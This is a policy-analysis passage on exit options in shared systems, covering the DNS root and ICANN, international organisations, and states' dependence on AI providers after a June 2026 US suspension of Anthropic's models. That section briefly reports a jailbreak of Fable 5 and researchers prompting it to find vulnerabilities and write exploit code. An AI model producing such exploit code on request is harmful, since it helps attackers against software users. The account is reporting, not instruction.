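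The root servers take their answers from the root zone file, which lists more than 1,400 endings, such as .fr and .com, and the addresses of the servers for each. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run the root servers and keep copies at well over a thousand sites. Verisign, the American company that runs .com, edits the file and distributes it. ICANN decides which new endings to add. It also performs the IANA functions, named after the older Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, by keeping records of who runs each ending, which blocks of numerical addresses each region has, and which codes internet protocols use. If Afnic, which runs .fr, moved its servers, it would tell the IANA staff, who would check the request and pass it to Verisign.

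The root server operators decide for themselves which file to copy. In January 1998 Jon Postel, the computer scientist who then ran IANA, asked the operators of eight root servers to copy the file from his machine instead of the official one, and they did. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, objected, and Postel reversed the change, which he described as a test.

### A change of settings

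Leaving the root is technically simple. Resolver software comes with the addresses of the root servers and a key for checking that the root zone file is genuine, and an administrator can replace both in minutes. The difficulty is that the same name may then lead to different places for different users.

Suppose a Dutch florist registers tulip.shop. In ICANN's root, .shop leads to a registry that lists the address of her website. A rival root has created its own .shop with a different registry, where a stranger has registered tulip.shop. A customer whose internet provider uses ICANN's root reaches the florist's website, while a neighbour whose provider uses the rival root types the same name and reaches the stranger's. Emails to the florist go astray in the same way. Browsers would catch some of this, because the companies that certify secure websites check ownership against ICANN's root,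 so the stranger would struggle to get a certificate. The florist loses customers because of the neighbour's provider's choice of root, and she may never find out why.

The *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (RFC 2826, 2000) is the standard statement of this problem. In it, the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of engineers that oversees the internet's technical standards, called a single root "a technical constraint inherent in the design of the DNS" and concluded that more than one public root was not technically feasible. The board accepted that private networks could run their own names, but said they would still have to get global names from the global root.

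Stéphane Bortzmeyer, a French DNS engineer, disagreed with part of this in *RFC 2826* (Bortzmeyer, 2006). He called the board's document very political and pointed out that the DNS specifications describe a tree of names without stating that there can be only one. Experience supports him, since several alternative roots were already running when the board published its comment and the internet kept working.

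The board was right, however, about the problems of using separate roots. Atlantic Root Network was already selling names in .biz through an alternative root when ICANN approved a different .biz in November 2000, so the same .biz name could lead to two owners. New.net began selling names under .shop, .travel and other endings in 2001 and signed up several large internet providers. Most of the world still couldn't reach those names, so few businesses wanted them. ICANN later created its own .travel and .shop.

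From 2002, the European Open Root Server Network copied the contents of ICANN's root onto its own servers, so users lost nothing by switching to it. Its founders wanted to depend less on the United States. They closed it in 2008, though volunteers later revived it for some years.

What a country loses by leaving therefore depends on how far its new root differs from the old one. Suppose global names are worth V = 100 a year to a country. If its own root is an exact copy, the value of that root, A, is also 100. If the root copies everything except .com, which has about two-fifths of the world's registered names, A might fall to about 60, assuming every name is worth the same. A government can keep a copy ready at little expense, but it loses a lot if it changes what the names in that copy mean.

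### The American contract

From 2000, ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. The NTIA had to approve each change to the root zone file before Verisign published it. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* found no record that the NTIA ever refused one.

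The contract let the United States discipline ICANN without leaving the root, because the government could hire another operator to maintain the same file. The government came close to doing so in March 2012, when the NTIA cancelled its tender for the next contract because no bid met its requirements, which included stricter rules on conflicts of interest. ICANN improved its bid and won the contract that July.

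Washington also had informal influence. In August 2005 a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay approving .xxx, a proposed domain ending for pornography sites, and ICANN rejected the proposal in 2007. The applicant took the decision to an independent review panel, which found in 2010 that ICANN's board had not applied its own policy neutrally. ICANN approved .xxx in 2011.

Other governments objected to one state holding this power. At the United Nations summits on the information society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, countries including China, Brazil and Iran wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. In September 2005 the European Union surprised Washington by proposing a model that would give governments a larger role. The US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, wrote to her British counterpart, Jack Straw, whose country then held the EU presidency, to defend ICANN.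 The Tunis summit left the contract unchanged. It created the Internet Governance Forum, which can discuss policy but not make it, and declared that countries should not be involved in decisions about another country's domain ending.

The critics had little bargaining power. Any of them could have copied the root, but none seemed ready to run a different one, so the US government could wait without much risk.

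Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 made the American role harder to defend. That October the heads of ICANN and the main internet standards bodies called for ICANN's faster globalisation. In March 2014 the NTIA offered to let the contract lapse if the internet's users could agree on a replacement, but it ruled out any plan that put governments in charge.

The ICG, a group of 30 people representing 13 communities of users and specialists, assembled the plan. Its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal* made the part about names conditional on ICANN adopting new accountability mechanisms. ICANN wanted to be free of the contract, so its users could demand new powers in return, much as Intelsat's weaker members had used the renegotiation clause of 1964. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a Texas judge refused to block it, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

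### The powers of 2016

ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) give the users' powers to an association called the Empowered Community. Its five members are groups within ICANN that represent the regional address registries, the operators of country endings such as .fr, the businesses and others concerned with generic endings such as .com, ordinary internet users, and governments.

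ICANN's board has 16 voting directors. The Empowered Community formally appoints all of them except the president. Before being appointed, each of these 15 must sign a letter that takes effect as a resignation if the community removes them. A nominating committee nominates eight of the 15. The group that nominated one of the other seven can remove that director on its own initiative.

A user who wants to remove the whole board can petition one of the five groups, which has 21 days to accept the petition and then seven days to find two more groups that support it. A public forum follows within another 21 days, and the groups then have 21 days to vote. If four groups support the recall and no more than one objects, the directors lose their seats. The process takes 70 days at most, unless the groups hold the forum at a later ICANN meeting. If ICANN ignored the result, the community could go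 to mediation, independent review or a Californian court.

Other powers work in a similar way:

| Power | Groups needed | Use by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw | 3 for, at most 1 against | Several times, including July 2026 |
| Reject an ordinary bylaw change | 3 for, at most 1 against | A petition failed in June 2026 |
| Ask the board to reconsider a decision | 3 for, at most 1 against | A petition failed in July 2025 |
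| Remove a director from the nominating committee's list | 3 for, at most 1 against | None known |
| Reject a budget | 4 for, at most 1 against | None known |
| Recall the whole board | 4 for, at most 1 against | None known |

The first attempt to use these powers against ICANN came in 2025, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN to review reviews after review review request fails*. The bylaws required regular reviews of ICANN's accountability, and the next one was more than a year late. The At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), which represents ordinary users, asked the other groups to challenge the delay, but none supported it. The country-code group objected that the reviews had become a growing burden and that ICANN should rethink the whole review system first.

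In May 2026 ICANN's board approved a bylaw change that paused the reviews for up to two years. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculated that the next accountability review might not report until September 2029, nine years after the last. The Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that no other group supported the petition before the deadline. The users' representatives had now failed twice to defend one of the main checks on ICANN, because other users did not think it was worth the trouble. A few weeks later, all the groups except the governments approved two uncontroversial changes, according to the Administration's *Empowered Community Approval Notice* (2026).

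### Replacing the operator

The IANA staff work for Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate that ICANN set up in 2016 so that somebody else could take over its work. For names, the process has five steps:

1. A committee of PTI's customers, mainly the registries, monitors its performance. If PTI doesn't correct a problem under the procedures in its contract, the councils of the country-code and generic-name groups examine what happened.
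2. Both councils can then call a special review, by a supermajority (two-thirds, in the case of the country-code council, unless its own rules set another figure).
3. If the reviewers recommend separation, both councils must approve by a supermajority again. The ICANN board can refuse only with the votes of two-thirds of its directors, or 11 of 16. The Empowered Community can reject the board's approval.
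4. A new working group recommends what to do. If it wants a tender and the councils, board and community agree, it invites bids, which PTI can also submit, and picks a winner.
5. The same bodies approve the choice. ICANN must then sign a contract with the new operator and pay for the move, and it can't raise the registries' fees to cover that cost.

The right to replace the operator gives users most of the benefit of leaving without the cost. The root zone file would stay the same and tulip.shop would still lead to the florist, so A would be almost equal to V. The new operator would need a small staff and a set of public records, whereas a successor to an AI provider would have much more to take over.

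The main weakness is that the board can protect its own affiliate. If 11 directors refuse a separation, ICANN must hold a forum and the board must reconsider within 45 days, but the board can refuse again. The users would then have to rely on mediation and independent review. They also have to win supermajorities in both councils at least four times.

PTI's other customers can leave more easily. The regional address registries have their own contract with ICANN, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the protocols, can end its agreement on six months' notice.

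ICANN has held two regular reviews of PTI since 2016, according to its lawyer Samantha Eisner (ICANN 2026, transcript). No special review or separation appears to have begun. Their absence is weak evidence about whether the process would work, since PTI does a routine job and its customers have had little to complain about.

### Governments and the .org sale

A government has less say in ICANN than a bank has in SWIFT. No government official who works on policy can be a director, and governments together have one of the five votes in the Empowered Community. Brazil and Peru, for example, could not stop Amazon, the retailer, from getting the .amazon domain ending. The governments' committee advised against Amazon's application in 2013 and ICANN rejected it in 2014, but Amazon won an independent review in 2017 and ICANN let the company have the ending in 2019.

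A single American state had more influence over .org. In November 2019 the Internet Society, a non-profit, agreed to sell the registry that runs .org to Ethos Capital, a private-equity firm, for $1.135 billion. About 10 million names ended in .org, many of them held by charities. ICANN had removed the limits on .org prices a few months earlier, and hundreds of organisations protested that a buyer with investors to repay would raise prices.

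These charities could have moved to another domain ending, but every link, email address and leaflet with the old name would have stopped working or, worse, led to somebody else. Protest was their best option, and ICANN could approve or refuse a change of owner. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who oversees non-profit companies in the state, urged it to refuse. ICANN did so on 30 April, citing the $360 million of debt the registry would take on and its change from a public-interest body to one that served investors.

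The Empowered Community played no part. Critics had argued that it was unlikely to step in because four of its five groups had representatives with past or present ties to registry operators. As with La Poste and SWIFT, a regulator with legal power over the operator did more for users than the operator's own rules.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, .ru, .рф and .su, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March, saying that ICANN had to stay neutral and that its policies gave it no power to disconnect a country. The same day, the EU announced the first Russian banks it would cut off from SWIFT.

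The difference was mostly legal. The EU could order SWIFT to act, but ICANN has no regulatory authority from any government, and its bylaws forbid it to act outside its mission. American courts have also been reluctant to act through ICANN. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let victims of attacks that US courts had blamed on Iran seize the .ir ending as compensation, partly because of the harm to other users. ICANN is still a Californian company, however, and nobody has tested whether it could resist a direct order from Congress or the US Treasury.

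Removing .ru would also have hurt outsiders more than it hurt the Russian state. Ukrainians and others abroad would have lost access to Russian websites, while resolvers inside Russia could have kept using their own copy of the records.

### The UN's 20-year review

On 17 December 2025, in its review of the results of the Geneva and Tunis summits, the UN General Assembly adopted a text by consensus that made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The text also kept the principle that governments, companies, engineers and civil society all take part in running the internet. Some governments had wanted in 2005 to move the root to an intergovernmental body. The text did not do this, but it gave them a permanent forum for their objections. The General Assembly will return to the subject in 2035.

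Many governments have less reason to want more control over the root, because they can block names at home without leaving it. For example, they order internet providers to make their resolvers withhold the address of a gambling or piracy website, without affecting the rest of the internet.

### Russia's national DNS

Russia has prepared to go further. A law that President Putin signed in May 2019 required internet providers to install state-controlled filtering equipment and let the regulator, Roskomnadzor, take central control of traffic in an emergency. It also ordered a national DNS, which providers have had to use since 2021. This system keeps its own copies of the records so that Russian names will still work if foreign servers become unreachable.

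After the first disconnection drill, in December 2019, the Russian government announced that ordinary users had noticed nothing, but it published no data that outsiders could check. Russian media reported that the national railway's website failed during a later drill, in July 2023. During another in December 2024, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign services, including YouTube and WhatsApp, for about a day. Many VPNs, which disguise where traffic is going, did not help.

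These drills show that Russia can isolate a region for a day, but not that its economy could cope with months of isolation, when companies would discover which of their systems depended on foreign software and servers. The drills also test much more than the DNS, since Russia isolates a region mainly through filters and the links between networks. A national DNS doesn't protect against mistakes made in Russia either. In January 2024 a fault in the digital signatures for .ru, which a Russian organisation manages, made many Russian websites unreachable for several hours.

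Russia has since used the system to change what its citizens can find. In February 2026, Russian media reported that Roskomnadzor had removed the domain names of WhatsApp and YouTube from the national DNS. Resolvers that relied on it could no longer find either service, although the names still worked in the rest of the world.

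## What threats to leave have won: studies and cases, 2015–2026

Russia has prepared for years to run domain names without ICANN, but there is no sign that this has given it more say over the root. Intelsat's weaker members won better terms once they could realistically expect to launch their own satellites. These two cases differ in too many other ways to show whether a better outside option usually gives a state more influence. Since 2015 political scientists have compared organisations more systematically to find out.

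### The IMF and the World Bank

Lipscy's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015) starts from the economics of competition between firms. A dissatisfied member of an organisation can credibly threaten to leave if it has good alternatives, so the others must change the rules or lose members. If the alternatives are poor, the states that benefit from the existing rules can refuse to change them and the organisation will still survive.

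Lipscy tested this on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, and the World Bank, which lends for development. The two have the same members and internal rules, so these cannot explain a difference in how quickly the institutions change. But the World Bank is easier to replace. A government that dislikes it can give aid directly or through another body, while a rival to the IMF would have to monitor finances around the world, have large sums ready at short notice and take the blame for unpopular loan conditions. Lipscy therefore expected states with growing economies to gain influence faster at the Bank.

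*US-Japan Cooperation on the Reform of International Organizations* (Lipscy 2011) measures a country's influence in the IMF by dividing its share of the votes by its share of the world economy. A country with 10 percent of the world's output and 5 percent of the votes would score 0.5. Between 1960 and 2004, Germany, Italy and Japan, which had lost the Second World War and missed the founding negotiations, had fewer votes than their economies would have justified, while the United States, Britain, France and Canada had more.

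Lipscy found that bargaining outcomes at the World Bank and the IMF "diverged sharply", as his theory predicted. In the early 1980s, for example, Japan demanded more votes and more Japanese staff at both institutions and threatened to withhold money. It became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in 1984, but the IMF's members did not agree to give it joint second place, with Germany, until 1990.

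The comparison is cleaner than most in international politics, but the result has another possible explanation. A country's IMF quota affects how much it can borrow as well as how many votes it has, so members may have resisted change there because they had more to lose, and not only because Japan had no alternative to the Fund. Japan also threatened to withhold money rather than to leave, so its success is evidence of the influence a large donor has when it can spend its money elsewhere.

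Many Asian governments thought the IMF had imposed harsh terms during the financial crisis of 1997–98 because Asia had too few votes. They later tried to create an alternative, the Chiang Mai Initiative, under which they agreed to lend one another foreign currency. No member is known to have borrowed from it, and most of the money is available only to countries that also have an IMF programme. It has therefore done little to make leaving the IMF easier.

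### Threats that fell short

*Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy, 2017) applies the theory to other organisations, including Intelsat and ICANN. It opens with threats to leave that won less than the states making them wanted. In June 1926 Brazil and Spain announced that they would leave the League of Nations because it planned to give Germany a permanent seat on its Council but not them. The permanent members offered them seats that they could hold indefinitely if the Assembly kept electing them, but both countries refused. Spain later changed its mind and stayed, while Brazil left for good.

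In 1984 the United States threatened to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The United States paid the largest share of the budget but had one vote, like every other member, and it wanted decisions to require the support of the main contributors. The other members refused, so the United States left. An American official had predicted that the threat would speed up reform, but Lipscy dates serious reform to 1999, when a new director general took over. The United States returned in 2003.

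The threat to leave UNESCO was credible, since the United States carried it out. It failed because the other members were more willing to lose their largest contributor's money than their majority. For a threat to work, the remaining members must believe it and expect the departure to hurt them more than the concession would.

Threats to leave the International Whaling Commission were more effective around 1960 than from the 1980s on. In 1959, several whaling countries threatened to leave over changes to their quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left but came back in 1962, after further reforms. In 1982, the commission agreed to stop all commercial whaling. Canada left that year, Iceland left in 1992, and Japan left in 2018 after years of failed negotiation. By the 1980s most members had no whaling industry, so a whaling country had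 little to offer them in return for a change of policy.

### Counting the exits

Famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses newspaper archives to count 488 exits since 1914 across 534 organisations. Most were voluntary withdrawals (387 up to 2022), and the rest were suspensions. Withdrawals averaged only three or four a year, and the rate has not risen recently.

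States that withdraw tend to disagree with the other members on policy and to be losing power relative to them. A declining state has a reason to act early, because its threat to leave will carry less weight later. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism. About half of the states that withdraw eventually return.

They also report that states do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave. This figure does not show how often threats work, because a state may stay either after winning what it wanted or after others refused its demands. Donald Trump's 2018 threat to pull the United States out of NATO had a result somewhere in between. Other members then moved faster towards their 2014 promise to spend 2 percent of national income on defence, but their spending had been rising since Russia annexed Crimea, so the threat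 explains only part of the increase.

Counting threats also misses the concessions that members make before anyone threatens to leave. If the larger members know how much a smaller one will tolerate, they can stop just short of that limit. The smaller member's outside option then protects it without any threat for newspapers to report.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 international organisations in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* and found that withdrawals do not, on average, make an organisation more likely to close. The risk rises when a founding member leaves. When an economically powerful member leaves, the organisation tends to last longer, apparently because the remaining members reform it or find it easier to agree. An ordinary member's threat to leave is therefore weaker, since the others can expect the organisation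 to continue without it.

It does not necessarily help either when several members leave. Eight states followed Britain out of the UN Industrial Development Organization between 2012 and 2017, starting with Lithuania and ending with Slovakia. They left one or two at a time, so the organisation never faced a joint demand from all of them, and it still exists.

### Why leaving looks cheap

Countries that withdrew from economic organisations suffered limited material losses on average, according to a chapter of the same scholars' 2025 book, *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*. Their reputations suffered more, as investors saw them as riskier and other states were less likely to sign treaties with them or elect them to the UN Security Council.

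Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute the small losses partly to governments choosing which organisations to leave. Governments also find substitutes, and some gain from leaving. The small losses therefore do not show that leaving an international organisation generally does little harm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country belongs to ten organisations. Leaving any of eight would cost it 1 a year, and leaving either of the other two would cost it 50. It leaves three of those eight. A researcher who studies these departures finds an average cost of 1, but the average across all ten organisations is 10.8. The researcher learns nothing about the cost of leaving the other two, because the country never left them.

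The same problem arises in applying these figures to SWIFT or the DNS root. Hardly any state has left such systems voluntarily, so they contribute almost nothing to the average. The best evidence comes from states that lost access against their will, such as Iran, but those cases combine the loss of access with other sanctions.

### The postal union, 2018–2019

The clearest recent success for a threat to leave came at the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency founded in 1874. When someone in China posts a parcel to Ohio, China's post office collects the postage and the United States Postal Service delivers the parcel. China's post office pays the Postal Service a fee for this, called terminal dues, which the union's members set. Countries that the union classed as developing, which for a long time included China, paid low fees for small packets.

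This mattered little when most foreign mail was letters, but online shopping filled the system with cheap goods. Suppose an American shop pays $5 to post a small packet within the United States, while the Postal Service receives only $1.50 for delivering the same packet from a seller in Shenzhen. The Chinese seller can charge less for postage than the American shop, and the Postal Service may not cover its costs. American retailers had complained about this for years.

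In October 2018 the Trump administration gave the Universal Postal Union one year's notice of withdrawal, as the union's constitution requires. It said it would set its own rates for incoming packets but would stay if the union agreed to change the system. The union called an extraordinary congress in Geneva in September 2019, three weeks before the notice ran out. Members first voted 78 to 57 against a US-backed proposal to let every country set its own rates at once.

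They agreed on a compromise. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of such mail a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and the others could phase theirs in from 2021. Initially, the new rates could not exceed 70 percent of the domestic price for a similar service. In the invented example, the fee for the packet from Shenzhen could therefore rise from $1.50 to $3.50. The United States promised the union $40 million over five years and withdrew its notice to leave before the notice period ended.

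The threat was credible partly because the United States had a tolerable alternative. The union owns no lorries or sorting offices, so American postal workers could have kept delivering foreign mail under agreements with individual countries, and the Postal Service already had some. Leaving would also have let Washington raise the fees it was complaining about. Other countries' exporters needed American postal workers to deliver their goods.

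Leaving would still have forced the Postal Service to replace arrangements with nearly every country within weeks, and election officials worried about ballots from Americans overseas. Both sides therefore had a reason to settle. It also helped that the demand was narrow and that 57 members had been willing to go further than the final deal. If a country that received little foreign mail had given the same notice, the union probably would not have called a special congress to keep it.

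### The American list of 2026

On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. The retreat is less general than the list makes it look. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these are on the list, including the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, funds and coalitions. A few of the UN bodies, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States could not withdraw from them.

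The list left out the agencies that coordinate shared technical systems. The United States stayed in ICAO, the postal union and the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It also stayed in the World Bank, where it has the most votes, and in the UN itself, where it has a veto on the Security Council.

We would expect this pattern if governments leave where leaving does them little harm. But the United States also has unusual influence in several of the bodies it stayed in, and may have stayed for that reason. It did leave one large agency that does technical work, the World Health Organization, in January 2026. Its third departure from UNESCO takes effect on 31 December 2026.

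### The right to leave

Many founding treaties include an exit clause, which lets a member withdraw lawfully. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans (2024), in *Insuring the Weak*, argue that weak states demand such clauses as protection against stronger ones. If this is right, clauses should be rarer where every member has a veto, because a state that can block a harmful decision has less need to escape it. The working-paper version of the study counted 264 organisations:

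| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority, one vote each | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

The gap remained when Daßler and colleagues allowed for differences such as the organisation's subject and how unequal its founders were. They do not claim that voting rules cause exit clauses, since founders negotiate both at the same time. However, there is some direct evidence of the motive. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* quotes a US State Department adviser who wrote, when the IMF was being set up, that small nations' ability to withdraw "acts as a brake" on the larger ones.

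Their model fits the invented member from the start of this reference, for which the shared system was worth 10 more than the alternative and switching cost 15. Without a clause that makes leaving free, the stronger members can impose a burden of up to 25 before the member leaves, which makes it 15 worse off than if it had never joined. With such a clause they can impose only 10, and if the member has a veto they can impose nothing. A weak state that foresees this will refuse to join without either free exit or a veto.

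But a clause can remove only the legal penalties for leaving and some of the damage to a state's reputation. The state must still retrain staff and replace equipment. If those account for 12 of the 15, the clause lowers the maximum burden from 25 to 22. A clause also cannot provide an alternative, which Intelsat's first members lacked.

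## States' dependence on AI providers and the June 2026 suspension

Governments and companies increasingly depend on AI models that a few private firms run. Most customers have no copy of the model and send requests over the internet to the firm that made it, or to a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft that hosts it. No treaty gives a state a right to this service or a vote on how the firm runs it. The firm can end the service at once, as SWIFT can disconnect a bank, and the firm's home government can order it to.

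*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which shows that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for developing and running frontier models, the most capable of their time. All fifty top-ranked models come from those two countries. But several American firms compete to sell similar models, so a customer that loses one supplier may lose very little. Two events in 2026 gave the first good evidence of how much such a customer loses. In June the US government cut foreigners off from one company's best models, and for months before that the Pentagon had been trying to stop using the same company.

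### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen organisations look for software weaknesses before attackers find them.

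At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government that barred any foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

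The Commerce Department had used its power to control exports, which normally covers shipments of goods and transfers of technology. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls against access to a running AI model. Until then, the United States had generally not treated a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers as an export. The department published no criteria for the decision and at first made no exception for allies.

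The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), which consisted largely of asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The company complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

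Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the controls ended. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could get elsewhere. But Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's tests.

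The government relaxed the order on 26 June to let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models, information about jailbreaks and a share of its computing power for testing. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, welcomed the company's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". Foreign customers had also lost the service, but they had no part in the agreement that restored it.

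### Who lost what

Fable 5 had been public for three days when its users lost access. Some businesses had already built it into their daily work, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that these businesses' tasks stopped halfway through. Customers who used the model through a large cloud platform lost it at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of whose servers it used. Few of them had any contractual remedy, since Anthropic had cut off access to comply with the law.

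Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, which many customers had been using until that week. Suppose Fable 5 was worth V = 100 a year to a software firm and Opus 4.8 was worth A = 90. The firm was then losing value at a rate of 10 a year, or about 0.5 over the nineteen days. If Opus 4.8 and every comparable model had disappeared as well, the loss would have been about 5, plus the cost of the disruption. Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, similarly notes that few institutions had come to depend on these particular models.

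The foreign partners in Project Glasswing probably lost more, because no public model was as good at finding weaknesses in software. Before the order, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in "more than 15 countries", including health, power, water and communications providers, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). Some Indian government agencies also had access, according to unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The first relaxation of the order, on 26 June, favoured American organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for more foreign partners.

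The suspension is therefore weak evidence of how well foreign users would cope with a broader cut-off. It was short, it covered two new models from one company, and users could still get the next-best model from the same supplier. An order to every American AI company would remove most of the alternatives that made this suspension tolerable.

### Macron, Modi and the "trusted partners"

The leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France three days after the order. Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington turned off access like a light switch. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies,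 told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset".

Macron's warning amounts to a threat of exit. If foreign customers think they may lose American models without notice, some will pay for a second supplier or accept a slightly worse one, and the American companies will lose revenue. This gives the companies a reason to lobby Washington on their foreign customers' behalf. Woodward and Rogoyski think dependence on foreign revenue discourages the companies from withdrawing their services, but note that the June order overrode those commercial interests.

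India had less leverage than France and asked for access instead. Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who attended the G7 as a guest, said democratic countries should have advanced models that can protect their critical infrastructure, according to Digital Watch's *Prime Minister Modi promotes human-centred AI governance at G7*. American and Indian officials then discussed how to avoid abrupt cut-offs that could disrupt India's public services, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026).

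The leaders at Evian discussed giving selected "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. G7 countries would use them to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Macron expected progress within weeks. The scheme would help the governments selected, but Washington would still choose them. Woodward and Rogoyski expect states to face conditions for continued access, such as limits on working with Chinese companies.

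Washington had already begun to apply the idea to other companies. By 1 July it had asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

France then tried to get the G7 to test frontier models together. In September and October its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the other members to set up a high-level group to do this and to share information on risks and incidents. The United States would not join a statement with the other six. A White House official said the proposal was vague and risked unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a report by Politico Europe. France planned to try again in December.

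On 9 November Macron won support from governments and seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the aim of making advanced AI "widely available to all". The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Six days later the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the declaration calls for reducing "excessive" dependence and sets up working groups. No state appears to have obtained a binding guarantee that Washington will not suspend its access again.

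### The Pentagon tries to leave

The US government had itself been trying to stop relying on Anthropic since February. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let the military use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because it did not want its models used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries, as the Atlantic Council notes.

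The Pentagon had good alternatives. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its classified networks. But Anthropic's Claude had been the first frontier model cleared for those networks, and the military used it through software from Palantir, a defence contractor. Newspapers reported that American forces used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began the day after the order. An internal memo in March set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products and allowed exemptions for critical work that had no viable substitute.

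The Pentagon's outside option was nearly as good as the service it was leaving, so in the inequality almost the whole cost of exit was the cost of switching. A replacement had to pass security checks, connect to existing software and win the trust of staff who had learned to work with Claude. Six months was apparently long enough to plan for that in most of the military's work. A ministry that uses a chatbot to draft letters could probably switch in days.

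Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other version while it considered the case, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic out of its contracts. In July the Atlantic Council described the company as still contesting the designation in court.

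Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The company says it spent the ten weeks before 30 June helping the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies with a policy on frontier AI. Anthropic did not give way on the contract terms, and it kept releasing new models after the Pentagon left. A customer as large as the Pentagon could still hurt the company by discouraging other contractors from using it. Most foreign governments buy too little for their departure to have the same effect.

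### How easily customers switch

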